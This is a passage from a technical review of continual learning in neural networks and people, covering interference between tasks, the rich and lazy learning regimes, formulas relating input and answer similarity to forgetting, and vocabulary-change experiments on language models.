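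The Same case also has some interference if all layers train together, because the shared weights grow along with the new item's code. In a two-layer network, the strength a of the shared weights and the strength p of the new code satisfy a² − p² = s, where s is the strength of the old association. If the new association has to be as strong as the old one, then ap = s. For s = 1, this gives p = 0.79 and a = 1.27, so the old item's output becomes 27% too large. Holton and colleagues' scores depend only on angles, so this change would barely affect them.

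Depth matters more for the Far case. A two-layer network can start learning a doubly new item without changing old outputs, but with three or more layers, every direction that initially leads off the plateau also changes some old output. A route without interference still exists, but it is slow. In a three-layer simulation, this route took 19.2 units of time to leave the plateau, while networks with small random weights took 6.5 to 8.9 and disturbed old outputs on the way. The clean separation in the Far networks may therefore depend on their having only two layers.

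All this damage comes from learning the rules one after the other. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, instead trained one network on two family trees together, one English and one Italian, with the same structure and 12 people in each. Every person had a separate input unit, so the inputs gave no hint about who corresponded to whom, and training had to find internal codes that captured features such as age. The network generalised poorly when training left out many of the facts. Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, showed that in deep linear networks trained on noisy data, the benefit of joint training depends on how strong each task's signal is compared with the noise, and on how well the two tasks' input features align. In their theory, a feature is detectable in the data only if its strength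 exceeds the fourth root of the ratio of outputs to inputs. Suppose two tasks each have half as many outputs as inputs and rely on the same input feature with strength 0.8. The threshold is 0.84, so the feature can't be detected from either task alone. Together the tasks have as many outputs as inputs, which raises the threshold to 1, but the feature's combined strength is √(0.8² + 0.8²) = 1.13, so joint training can find it. The plant tasks have no input features in common, but their outputs align.

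### What people did

The human groups ranked in the same order as the networks, with smaller differences between them. At the switch to task B, accuracy in the Far group fell by about 0.24 more than in the Same group and by about 0.18 more than in the Near group. At retest, the Near group used rule B more than the Far group, scoring about 0.2 higher on interference. Holton and colleagues ran the study twice and found both effects each time.

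In the Far group, the networks no longer resembled people. Their first answers in task B were almost all on the wrong side of the ring, whereas people's were widely scattered. A person who applies rule A to the first new plant and is wrong by half the ring can stop trusting the rule before the second plant, but a network that learns in small steps cannot. So people may have rejected the old rule quickly, while the networks kept applying it until their weights changed.

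The interference result excludes the 14% of people in the Near and Far groups who were still using rule A in task B. This exclusion was preregistered, and it makes sense if the question is how learning rule B affects rule A. But it removed 21 people from the Near group and only 7 from the Far group, and people who never adopted rule B would probably have kept using rule A at retest. Including them would have made the Near group's interference look smaller.

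### Lumpers and splitters

The Near group's average masks the difference between people who switched to rule B for the old plants and people who went straight back to rule A, with few in between. Holton and colleagues call those who switched "lumpers" and those who went back "splitters", after Charles Darwin's terms for naturalists who merged species and naturalists who divided them. Lumpers made up 47.5% of the people analysed (38 of 80), or 38% of the full Near group.

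They explained the split using two regimes in which a neural network can learn the same task. Small starting weights produce the *rich* regime, in which the hidden layer develops representations that mirror the structure of the task. Large starting weights produce the *lazy* regime, in which the hidden layer barely changes from its random starting point and most of the learning happens in the readout. Flesch and colleagues add in their review of continual learning that error falls quickly and smoothly in lazy networks but usually passes through plateaus in rich ones.

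Holton and colleagues drew the encoder's starting weights from a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.001 to make a network rich, or 2 to make it lazy. They compared both kinds of network with the people in the Near group.

| Measure | Lumpers | Splitters | Rich networks | Lazy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in winter accuracy at the switch to task B | −0.06 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
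| Winter accuracy on the plant without winter feedback | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Summer accuracy in task A | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Remembering in which half a plant first appeared | 75.5% | 90.2% | – | – |
| Interference score | high by definition | low by definition | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Angle between the two tasks' hidden planes | – | – | 0.5° | 75.1° |

Summer positions have to be memorised plant by plant, whereas winter positions follow from the rule. Lumpers did better than splitters wherever the rule helped, but worse on summer positions throughout the study. A difference in effort would not produce this pattern, because more attentive people should do better on both. Lumpers were already better at the plant without winter feedback during task A, before there was a second rule to confuse with the first.

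The networks' codes suggest why transferring a rule to new plants competes with keeping the old rule. In a rich network, a plant's code consists almost entirely of its summer position. Feedback about summer moves the code within the shared plane, and the winter answer moves with it, so the network can place a plant whose winter position it has never seen. But an old and a new plant with the same summer position get the same code, and the readout cannot produce two different winter answers from one code. The network can then hold only one rule at a time, and its code for a plant no longer records which task the plant came from.

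In a lazy network, each plant has a nearly random code spread over 50 hidden units. Two random codes of that length typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.14, so correcting the output for one plant hardly affects the output for another. This protects the old rule, but the network also learns almost nothing about winter from summer feedback, because the two seasons use different readout weights and the code does not change.

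A hidden layer with 50 units easily fits two planes 15° apart, and one network could hold both rules without competition if each set of plants had its own codes in four dimensions. Gradient descent on one task at a time, starting from small weights, did not find such codes.

It is less clear that lumpers and splitters differ in the way the networks do. Splitters scored 0.69 on the untrained plant, well above the 0.5 expected from random answers, so many of them had learned something about the rule. Holton and colleagues recorded no brain activity, and nothing in the brain corresponds directly to the size of a network's starting weights. They also don't know whether someone who splits in this task would split in another. They tested other explanations by simulating networks with EWC, with rehearsal of old examples and with separate modules for each task. None of these matched the splitters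 as well as lazy networks did, since splitters avoided interference but generalised less well.

### A recurrent network forgets the opposite rule too

Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, ran the plant task on recurrent networks, using the 305 trial sequences from the original study. The networks ran for two steps on each trial. One version had a single population of 50 units. The other, which they call modular, had two populations of 25 units, each receiving the plants from only one task. Korte and colleagues multiplied the starting weights by factors between 0.001 and 2 to move the networks from the rich regime to the lazy one.

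With large starting weights, the modular and single networks behaved alike. With small ones, the modular network kept task A while the single network lost accuracy on it, most of all in the Far group. In the linear networks, by contrast, the Far group forgot nothing. Part of the reversal is arithmetic, because a learner that switches completely to rule B loses 0.17 in accuracy in the Near group and the maximum of 1 in the Far group. Still, the single network showed interference in the Far group and the linear networks did not. Several differences between them could matter. The single network has nonlinear units and a readout bias that all plants share, and the second step gives the signal a three-layer route through the network, the depth at which Bindra and Panwar's protection for doubly new items breaks down.

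The modular network's success is weak evidence about learning. While the network trains on task B, the population for task A receives no input and produces only zeros, so neither that population's weights nor its readout weights get a gradient. Only the readout bias can change how the network responds to the old plants. The drawback is that the population for task B starts from scratch, and the network showed little transfer in any group.

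Korte and colleagues also report that the modular network's hidden planes for the two tasks were close together in the Same group, further apart in the Near group and furthest apart in the Far group. This is hard to reconcile with the design they describe. If each plant activates only one population, the two tasks' codes share no units, and their planes should be at 90° in every group.

### When the tasks share their inputs

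The plant task uses one-hot inputs, which remove all resemblance between plants, so it cannot test what happens when new inputs look like old ones. Bindra and Panwar tested this with images. They trained nonlinear networks on the digits 0 to 4, then taught them to give the digits 5 to 9 the same five labels. Training all the layers on the new digits lowered accuracy on the old digits by a median of 23.8 percentage points. Training only the first layer lowered it by 0.7 points, but these networks correctly labelled 48% of unseen images of the new digits, compared with 59% when all layers were trained and 38% before any training on them.

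Another version of the experiment used new images altered so that they did not overlap with the old ones, which is closer to using one-hot inputs. Training only the first layer then did not reduce accuracy on the old digits. But the networks classified only 12% of unseen new images correctly, below the 20% expected from guessing. They had memorised particular images without learning anything that applied to others.

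*Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines* (Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues, 2018), an older study, used identical inputs for both tasks and varied the order of training. About 200 people learned by trial and error which trees to plant in two gardens. The trees varied in leafiness and branchiness, but only leafiness mattered in one garden and only branchiness in the other. A picture of the garden appeared on every trial. Everyone had 200 training trials for each garden, given in one block per garden, in blocks of 20 or 2, or in random order, depending on the group. The final test mixed the gardens at random, used new trees and gave no feedback.

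The people who had trained in two long blocks did best on this test, even though they had switched gardens only once before. They were less influenced by the feature that didn't matter in the current garden, and they placed the boundary between good and bad trees more accurately. People who trained in random order tended towards a single compromise rule for both gardens. When the rules depended on a mixture of leafiness and branchiness that is hard to put into words, people trained in long blocks still placed the boundaries more accurately, but they also made more random errors, and the groups were equally accurate overall.

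Convolutional networks trained on the same images showed the opposite pattern. They learned both gardens almost perfectly when the images came in random order, but when the gardens came in blocks, their accuracy on the previous garden fell to chance after each switch. The early layers still represented similar-looking images similarly, while the representations in the deeper layers changed to fit the current garden.

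The opposite results for people in the two studies are less contradictory than they look because the tasks differed. Tree learners could tell from the garden which rule applied, and their two rules concerned different features. Near learners had no such cue, and their rules were similar enough to confuse.

What a learner knows beforehand also affects interference. Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues asked another set of participants to arrange the trees by similarity before the experiment. Those who already sorted them by leafiness and branchiness gained the most from long blocks. To give a network similar knowledge, the researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, to represent each tree with two numbers, which came to correspond to leafiness and branchiness. A network that received this compressed description forgot less under blocked training,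 but the forgetting did not disappear.

The brain-imaging study *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* trained 32 people on a similar task, and their accuracy rose from 64% to 88%. According to Flesch and colleagues' review, activity in parts of the parietal and frontal cortex represented the relevant feature for each garden on planes at right angles to each other. Rich networks do the same when they learn both gardens together, whereas these people had learned them in blocks. The same separation protected rule A in the Far networks.

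*Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* tries to reproduce the human results by adding two mechanisms to a plain network. The first lets the signal for the current garden switch off hidden units used for the other garden, so that training on one doesn't change the weights used for the other. The second makes that signal sluggish, so that it still carries traces of recent trials. When the gardens alternate at random, the signal mixes the two, and the units no longer separate cleanly by garden. A network with both mechanisms keeps the first garden's rule after blocked training and, like people, places its boundaries less accurately when the gardens alternate.

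## When does similarity between tasks help, and when does it cause forgetting?

In the plant task, two rules 30° apart interfered with each other more than two opposite rules did. Ramasesh and colleagues likewise found that image networks forget most when two tasks are moderately similar, but other researchers have reported that forgetting only rises with similarity, or only falls. Part of the disagreement comes from treating similarity as a single quantity. Two tasks can be alike in their inputs or in the answers they require, and a format change alters only the inputs. Hiratani varies the two kinds of similarity separately in a linear model and derives an exact formula for the effect of each.

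### Splitting similarity in two

In the model, a short list of numbers s, the *latent variable*, describes the content of each example. For a digit, one number might stand for a loop and another for a slant. The network receives only the input x = As and has to produce the answer y = Bs, so the matrix A sets the input format and B sets the answers. The network has no hidden layer, and its output is Wx.

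A second task has its own tables, A₂ and B₂. Hiratani fills all the tables with random numbers, but makes the entries of A₂ correlate with those of A₁ and the entries of B₂ with those of B₁. The *feature similarity*, a, is the correlation between A₁ and A₂, and the *readout similarity*, b, is the correlation between B₁ and B₂. In a pure format change, a = 0 and b = 1.

The tables are scaled so that a network that always answers zero has an average squared error of 1. Hiratani defines transfer as 1 minus the error on task 2 after training on task 1 only, and retention as 1 minus the error on task 1 after training on both. A score of 1 is therefore perfect, 0 is no better than always answering zero, and a negative score is worse. The transfer score measures performance on task 2 before any training on it, so unlike forward transfer as defined earlier, it doesn't include faster learning.

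The derivation relies on s being much shorter than x. The columns of a large random table are then nearly at right angles to each other, which gives A₁⁺A₁ = I and, approximately, A₁⁺A₂ = aI. Training on task 1 from zero weights ends at W₁ = B₁A₁⁺. For an input from task 2, this network outputs

W₁A₂s = B₁A₁⁺A₂s ≈ aB₁s

although the correct answer is B₂s. The average squared difference between the two is 1 − 2ab + a², so

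transfer = 1 − (1 − 2ab + a²) = a(2b − a)

Training on task 2 then takes the weights to the end point described earlier, W₂ = W₁(I − U₂U₂ᵀ) + B₂A₂⁺, which replaces the old weights only in the directions that the new inputs use. The output for an old input becomes

W₂A₁s ≈ B₁s + a(B₂ − aB₁)s

The second term is the damage. Its average square is a²(1 − 2ab + a²), which gives

retention = 1 − a²(a² − 2ab + 1)

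The bracketed expression is the network's error on task 2 before it trained on that task, so forgetting equals a² times that error.

| Second task | a | b | Transfer | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New format, same answers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half-changed format, same answers | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9375 |
| Same inputs, partly new answers | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
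| Same inputs, unrelated answers | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

After a complete format change, the new inputs point in directions that the network has never used, so its first answers are all zero and training changes only weights that the old inputs don't use. With a half-changed format, the network first gives the right answers at half strength, which leaves an error of 0.25. Correcting this raises the error on the old task by 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625.

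In the last two rows, the inputs are familiar, so the network gives its old answers. When b = 0.5, these are related to the new answers but far enough off that answering zero would do equally well. When the old and new answers are unrelated, the error is 2, because the network leaves out the new answer and gives the old one in its place, and each mistake adds to the error. After training on task 2, the network makes the same error on the old task.

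### Why familiar inputs are the dangerous ones

The formulas treat input similarity and answer similarity differently because the inputs determine which weights the network uses. If the inputs of two tasks have nothing in common, the tasks use different weights, and it doesn't matter whether their answers agree. When the inputs overlap, the tasks share weights, and the answers determine whether sharing them helps. Osgood's surface for people learning word pairs has the same shape.

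More overlap between inputs can make transfer worse. For a fixed b, transfer is highest when a = b and turns negative when a is more than twice b. With b = 0.5, transfer is 0.25 at a = 0.5 and falls to zero at a = 1, because the network responds to familiar inputs at full strength no matter how unreliable its old answers have become.

Bindra and Panwar found a similar ordering in a much larger network, a ResNet-18 that had learned five classes of CIFAR-10 photographs with 96% accuracy. They taught it 20 new images at a time and trained only one stage in each run. The table gives the median drop in accuracy on the five old classes for the stage whose training caused the smallest drop.

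| New images, all with labels the network already used | Accuracy lost on old classes |
|---|---|
| Photographs from the old classes, relabelled | 30.4 points |
| Photographs from unseen classes | 1.1 points |
| Images with heavy pixel noise | 0.2 points |
| Synthetic patterns in directions the old images barely use | 0.4 points |

The network had to fit only 20 images in each run, so these figures measure the effect of adding associations rather than learning a whole task. In the smaller convolutional network from the same study, photographs of unseen classes were about as novel as new photographs of the old classes. The share of activity outside the directions used by the old photographs differed by at most 3.3 percentage points between the two groups.

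### The worst case in the middle

If the answers stay the same (b = 1), forgetting is a²(1 − a)². As the formats become more alike, a² grows because the tasks share more weights, while (1 − a)² shrinks because there is less left to correct. Forgetting is zero at a = 0 and a = 1 and peaks at 0.0625 when a = 0.5, so moderately similar tasks cause the most forgetting for this kind of change.

The peak in forgetting disappears when the answers change even slightly. Setting the derivative of the forgetting formula to zero gives 1 − 3ab + 2a² = 0, which has a solution only if the readout similarity b is at least √8/3, or about 0.94. Below that, forgetting rises all the way from a = 0 to a = 1. An experimenter who varies only the format and one who varies both the format and the labels could therefore reach opposite conclusions about similarity and both be right.

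With b = 1, the damage is also of an unusually mild kind. The output for an old input is (1 + a − a²)Bs, which is the correct answer multiplied by at most 1.25. A classifier that picks its largest output would make no mistakes, even at the peak, so in this model forgetting would show up in squared error but not in accuracy.

### A check with shuffled digits

Hiratani tested the formulas on a version of permuted MNIST in which the latent variable s was the digit's binary code, so 9 was (1, 0, 0, 1). The target was a random projection of s. Hiratani controlled feature similarity by shuffling only some of the pixels, and readout similarity by changing the projection. The network had one hidden layer of ReLU units and learned by SGD.

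When the images stayed the same but the targets were unrelated, both transfer and retention were negative. When the images were fully shuffled and the targets stayed the same, retention was high and transfer was zero. At intermediate readout similarity, transfer rose and then fell as the images became more alike, matching the formula. Hiratani concluded that shuffling pixels is among the relatively harmless changes, and that benchmarks built on it give a narrow picture of continual learning. He found that methods that gate units or penalise weight changes also depend on both kinds of similarity.

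### Why shuffled digits can still cause severe forgetting

That conclusion seems to conflict with the heavy forgetting that Li and colleagues saw in networks trained with plain SGD on ten permuted versions, and that Mirzadeh and colleagues saw after five. But Pfülb and Gepperth found almost none with two. The number of tasks, the size of the network and the length of training all affect the outcome, and Hiratani's formulas describe a favourable case, with two tasks and far more inputs than latent variables.

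The effect of the number of tasks follows from the same algebra. Suppose that every pair of formats has feature similarity a and that the answers never change. Each new format adds a little to the output for the first task's inputs, always in the same direction. After t tasks, that output is too large by the fraction

(1 − a)(1 − (1 − a)^(t−1))

With an overlap of a = 0.1 between tasks, the network's output on the first task is 9% too large after two tasks, a squared error of about 0.008. After ten tasks it is 55% too large, and the squared error is 0.30. Shuffled digits overlap slightly with normal ones because pixel values are never negative and both have ink in some of the same places. Forgetting can therefore be small after two such tasks but large after many.

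*Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (Shan, Li and Sompolinsky, 2024) presents a theory of wide networks with many layers. In this theory, forgetting of the first task approaches a ceiling roughly exponentially as the network learns more tasks. Forgetting reaches its ceiling quickly when the tasks are similar. When they are dissimilar, it builds up slowly over a longer sequence and can end up higher.

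*The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) uses a second linear model to study how network size affects forgetting. The model is a regression with p weights, trained on data that occupy d directions. Task 2 has the same answers as task 1, but a random rotation scrambles a share α of the p input dimensions. The rotation stands in for shuffling pixels because it is easier to analyze mathematically. Training on task 2 converges to the task 2 solution closest to the task 1 solution.

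They derived a formula for the expected forgetting on the worst possible data, which simplifies in three cases. When p is much larger than d, forgetting is α²(1 − α)², which is Hiratani's result for b = 1 with a = 1 − α. When p equals d, it is 2α, so forgetting grows steadily as the formats become less alike. For a complete scramble (α = 1), it is r + 2r² − r³, where r = d/p. The table applies the general formula for large p, on a scale where 1 is the error of a model that always outputs zero.

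| Weights per data direction (p/d) | Half of the dimensions scrambled | All dimensions scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

A complete format change therefore causes the most forgetting in a model with little spare capacity and almost none in a heavily overparameterised one. Two random sets of d directions hardly overlap in a space with 100 times as many dimensions, but they have to overlap when the space has no dimensions to spare. Beyond a certain point, extra weights do not help much with the half-scrambled task, because half of each input stays where it was however large the space is. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that overparameterisation alone cannot always prevent forgetting. They saw the same interaction between model size and task similarity in fully connected networks trained on permuted images.

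Training length matters in a similar way. When the answers stayed the same, Hiratani's digit network at first had its lowest retention at an intermediate feature similarity, as the formula predicts. After long training, the dip was gone and retention changed steadily with similarity. Because identical tasks cause no forgetting, this means full shuffles had become the most harmful change, as they are in a model with little spare capacity. Hiratani's formulas assume unlimited data and training to convergence, but they describe a network without hidden layers, so they don't cover how a hidden layer's learned features might keep shifting as training continues.

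### A model with no hidden layer has nothing to reuse

In Hiratani's model, a format change cannot bring any transfer, because a single table of weights stores only which input goes with which output, like the vocabulary without the grammar in the Spanish example. If the new inputs use entirely new directions, the network's first output is zero, and the gradient (Wx − y)xᵀ is the same as in an untrained network. Earlier learning therefore cannot speed up the new task either.

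The digit experiment was also bound to show zero transfer, for a different reason. Hiratani's network had a hidden layer, but he measured transfer before training it on any shuffled images, when no network could have learned where each pixel had moved.

Adding a second layer of weights to a linear network changes the result. Suppose the network has learned to give an answer of size 1 for an old word, and a new word requires the same answer. The new word's code starts at zero, but the readout already works, so the first layer has an error signal to learn from. Under Bindra and Panwar's equations, the output for the new word reaches half its target after about 0.6 units of training time. A fresh network whose weights start at 0.01 needs 4.6 units, almost eight times as long, because it also has to build a readout. This forward transfer across a format change comes entirely from reusing the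 readout.

Reuse can also damage the old word, because the shared readout grows along with the new code. The old word's output, calculated earlier as 27% too large with two layers, is 47% too large with three layers and 62% too large with four by Bindra and Panwar's formula, because every additional shared layer grows too. But Bindra and Panwar prove that a new item disturbs only old items that rely on the same input-output components. In a simulation, those items changed by 0.29, while the others did not change beyond rounding error.

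*Putting a Face to Forgetting* gives a related result for the features inside a network. If two tasks activate entirely different features, the first task's features receive no gradient during the second task and do not change. A network that reuses its concepts for a new input format activates the old features, so training can change them. In Hiratani's model, zero transfer and perfect retention both result from the separation between tasks, so a hidden layer that shares features to gain transfer risks forgetting.

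### Hidden units that can be shared or spared

Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, had already separated feature similarity from readout similarity in networks with a hidden layer. A "student" network learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" network with fixed weights, and a second teacher defines the second task. For that task, the student keeps its first layer but gets new output weights. The old output weights stay unchanged so that the experimenters can still test the first task. Feature similarity is the overlap between the two teachers' first-layer weights, and readout similarity is the overlap between their output weights.

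The inputs in both tasks are random numbers from the same distribution, so shuffling the pixels is equivalent to reordering the second teacher's first-layer weights. The two teachers then have low feature similarity and identical readouts. The inputs of the two tasks share every unit, as permuted digits do, whereas Hiratani's pure format change uses new input directions.

Lee, Goldt and Saxe derived equations that track the student's error throughout training for very large inputs, and simulations with 10,000 inputs agreed closely with them. In the simplest case, each teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two, enough to represent both tasks perfectly. The student still forgot, and it forgot most when the teachers' features were moderately similar. Networks with rectifier units behaved in broadly the same way.

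The update rule suggests why forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity. A hidden unit's weights change in proportion to its new output weight and to the remaining error. If the teachers' features are unrelated, the unit that learned task 1 helps little with task 2, so its new output weight can stay small while the spare unit learns the new feature. If the features are nearly identical, the old unit barely has to change. In between, the old unit is useful enough to receive a large output weight but wrong enough that training turns it towards the new feature. The student forgets even though it has a spare unit, because gradient descent changes the unit that is already useful. When the starting weights prevent hidden units from specialising in this way, the peak disappears and forgetting changes steadily with similarity.

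In very wide networks, Lee, Goldt and Saxe found that feature and readout similarity affected forgetting in complicated and sometimes asymmetric ways. The effects differed for the initial rate, maximum and long-term level of forgetting, so the analysis gave no formula as simple as Hiratani's. They measured transfer as the fall in task 2 error after the switch, but left a comparison with a student trained only on task 2 for later work, so the results don't show whether the first task made the second easier to learn. Because task 2 starts with new output weights, the student also can't reuse the old readout, which a pure format change would leave intact.

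### Reuse across formats in newer theories

More recent theories of networks with hidden layers mostly concern forgetting and rarely cover the reuse of representations across input formats. Bindra and Panwar's theory of deep linear networks is the clearest exception.

Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2025), in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, study a setting close to a format change. Their tasks are versions of the XOR problem, in which the answer depends on how two features combine, so a network without a hidden layer cannot solve it. The examples in each task lie along input directions at right angles to those of the other tasks. The paper bounds forgetting in terms of the number of training steps, examples, tasks and hidden units. A network could satisfy such bounds by using separate hidden units for each task and reusing nothing.

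According to the Kempner Institute's *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations*, a theory by Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung explains how the geometry of neural activity patterns governs generalisation. The theory bears on which internal representations would be worth reusing. Whether training in a new format would connect to those representations, or leave them intact, is a separate question.

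The theory by Shan and colleagues covers deep networks with rectifier units and one readout for all tasks. In a simplified version, the error on task 1 after task 2 is

forgetting = 2(γ_RF − γ_rule)

The first quantity, relevant-feature similarity, is high when the tasks depend on the same features. The second, rule similarity, is high when the tasks also use those features in the same way. For identical inputs, the formula reduces to 2(1 − b), the same as Hiratani's with a = 1. Shan and colleagues tested it on sets of CIFAR-100 images with arbitrary labels, some of which they reused or flipped between tasks. The formula predicted forgetting accurately, but the overall similarity of the input features did not predict it. Two tasks can share many features without causing forgetting if those features don't affect the answers.

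On permuted images, Shan and colleagues found that forgetting after one new task increased with the share of pixels they shuffled and decreased as they added layers, from one up to nine. But in Bindra and Panwar's analysis, forgetting increased with depth. The hidden weights in Shan and colleagues' wide networks barely move from their random starting values, and additional random layers make the representations of two formats less alike. In Bindra and Panwar's networks, the layers have learned the first task, and each additional layer adds shared weights that training on the second task can change. The simplified theory for wide networks treats the hidden weights as fixed, so the hidden layers contain no learned concepts that a new format could reuse.

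The second half of the theory covers learned hidden layers, with a separate readout for each task. Shan and colleagues considered a network with one hidden layer and a very strong penalty on changing that layer's weights, so the network fits task 2 with the smallest possible change to them. The outcome depends on the number of training examples per hidden unit and on an overall similarity score γ_sim, which is 1 for identical tasks and 0 for unrelated ones.

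With fewer than one example per unit, the new readout can fit task 2 by itself, so the hidden layer doesn't change and the network forgets nothing. Between one and 1/γ_sim² examples per unit, the hidden layer has to change, but it changes only in ways that don't affect the old readout's output. The network still forgets nothing of task 1 and fits every training example of task 2, but it fails completely on new ones. Above 1/γ_sim² examples per unit, it generalises on task 2 but partly forgets task 1.

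If the similarity score is 0.5, the threshold is four examples per unit. Fully shuffled digits score about zero, so the threshold is infinite and no amount of data would get such a network to generalise in the new format. A network with a perfect retention score after a full pixel shuffle may therefore have memorised the new images without learning to recognise digits in them.

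## Does a language model reuse what it knows when its vocabulary changes?

Many experiments on reuse across input formats use language models, because engineers often want a trained model to handle new words or a new language. Changing a language model's vocabulary is like reordering the pixels in an image model's input.

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list that usually has tens of thousands of entries. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into these tokens. The input embeddings are a table with one row of numbers for each token. At each position in the text, the transformer layers combine the tokens' rows into a code h. To predict a token, the model multiplies h by each row of a second table, the *output embeddings*, which also has one row per token. This gives every token a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

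The proof for permuted pixels also applies to words. If a new vocabulary renames every token, reordering the rows of the input and output embedding tables in the same way gives the core the same vectors as before and makes the outputs match the new names. Renaming every token therefore never requires the core to change.

Finding the right rows is harder than with pixels because an input row receives a gradient only when its token appears in the text. A text of 15 million tokens contains each token in a 50,000-token vocabulary 300 times on average, but most appear far less often because a few common words fill much of any text. A central pixel in MNIST, by contrast, has ink in thousands of images. Unlike the input rows, every output row moves at every update, including the rows of words that the new text never uses. This is because the gradient for token k's output row is (p_k − y_k)h, where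 p_k is the probability that the model gave to the token, which is never exactly zero, and y_k is 1 if the token was the right answer and 0 otherwise.

### English with one thing changed at a time

Real languages differ in vocabulary, grammar and spelling at once. *Oolong* (Wu, Tamkin and Papadimitriou, 2022) separated these differences by altering English in one respect at a time. It started with RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which were pretrained mainly on English, and XLM-R, which was pretrained on many languages. It then tested them on altered versions of GLUE, a set of nine English language tasks.

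Some alterations changed only the word order, which became random, reversed, or like that of French or Japanese inside noun and verb phrases. Others removed the link between words and their codes. The researchers either shuffled the rows of the embedding table, so that each word got another word's code, or replaced all the rows with random numbers. Four more versions combined random rows with a different tokenizer, including French and Dutch ones that split English badly.

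The models then trained on the altered tasks, either directly or after further pretraining on 15 million tokens of altered English, about 0.45% of the amount of text in RoBERTa's original pretraining. The table gives RoBERTa's scores on two of the nine tasks. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and guessing gets about 0.33. In CoLA, it judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and the score is a correlation, so guessing gets 0.

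| Change to English | MNLI, direct | MNLI, after 15M tokens | CoLA, direct | CoLA, after 15M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| French or Japanese phrase order | 0.85–0.86 | 0.86 | 0.12–0.21 | 0.44–0.47 |
| Reversed words | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Random word order | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Lost word identity (seven versions) | 0.34–0.68 | 0.69–0.73 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.06 |

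Wu and colleagues conclude that models can largely recover from changes in word order but not from the loss of word identity, at least with this much data. All three models showed this pattern, as did RoBERTa on inference tasks in languages other than English.

The recovery from word-order changes is weaker evidence about grammar than it seems. On MNLI, even a random order lowers the score by only 0.06, so the task depends little on word order. On CoLA, which does depend on it, French and Japanese phrase order still lower the score by more than 0.1 after the extra pretraining. The results for lost word identity have a smaller problem. The researchers report that shuffled rows did less harm than random ones under direct training, but in their task-by-task results the shuffled versions are among the worst, and the French and Dutch tokenizers score far above the others. The columns are probably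 mislabelled, so the table above gives only the range.

*Oolong* measures how well a model copes with the altered language but never tests it on ordinary English afterwards, so it doesn't measure retention. It also compares each model with the undamaged original instead of with a network trained from scratch on the same 15 million tokens, so a score of 0.72 on MNLI doesn't show how much the old core helped.

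Chai, Liang and Duan (2022), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual Masked Language Models*, split word order into phrase order, such as whether the verb comes before its object, and what they call composition, which is how words group together into phrases. They pretrained models on English and one other language together, giving each language its own vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and altered only the English. Reordering English phrases changed accuracy on the other language's inference task by about one point or less, but composition mattered much more. This helps explain why random order hurt RoBERTa more than French order did, since a random shuffle breaks up the phrases and a French reordering keeps them together.

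The unaltered models in that study also show that one core can work with two vocabularies. They learned the inference task only in English, then scored 69% to 78% in six other languages, where guessing would score 33%. But they had learned both languages at the same time, as Hinton's network learned its two family trees, so the core never went through a change of vocabulary.

### One new row in a frozen model

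Embedding-only training tests more directly whether an old core can work with new words. It freezes everything except the embedding rows for the new tokens. Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as a Markov Matrix*, took Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with about three billion weights, and a token in its vocabulary that had no assigned meaning, written here as ◇. They taught the model that ◇ means multiplication, using 1,000 examples such as "20 ◇ 26 = 520". One version trained only the token's row of 3,072 numbers, and another trained every weight. The table gives the accuracy on number pairs not in the training set. The last column shows how often the model answered an addition problem with the product.

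| Version | a ◇ b | a * b | a + b | a + b answered with a × b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.8% | 63.5% | 100% | 0% |
| All weights trained | 77.2% | 77.0% | 0% | 76.2% |
| One row trained | 81.4% | 63.7% | 100% | 0% |

Training all the weights taught the model to multiply whenever it saw two numbers with a symbol between them, and it lost addition completely. Training only one row left addition fully intact. The design guaranteed this, because addition problems do not contain the new token and all the weights that process them are frozen.

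The accuracy on the new symbol is more informative because the symbol's row is the same in every problem, so it cannot hold the answer to any particular one. The ability to multiply unseen pairs must come from the frozen weights, and the row gives access to it. The new symbol outperformed the ordinary multiplication sign. Pethkar and colleagues suggest that the row combines several ways of asking for a product. The model got 58% to 65% of problems right when they wrote them with "*", "×", "times" or "multiplies", and 73.2% when they pooled the answers from all four.

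Seven models were also taught 100 invented words, in sentences such as "The fiber in glor helps regulate blood zorp levels." Training only the new rows gave the lowest loss on new sentences in six of the seven models and left the loss on ordinary Wikipedia text unchanged in all seven.

A third experiment used real languages, with 1,000 Wikipedia texts in Spanish, German or Arabic and the model Qwen2.5-3B. Embedding training again did best, but full training was a poor baseline because it was evidently too aggressive. After full training on Spanish, the model's loss on English had risen from 2.01 to 11.84, about the same as if it gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 150,000 (ln 150,000 ≈ 11.9). Its loss on Spanish was 5.56, against 2.30 for embedding training. Qwen2.5 had also learned all three languages during its original training, so these were not new vocabularies for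 its core.

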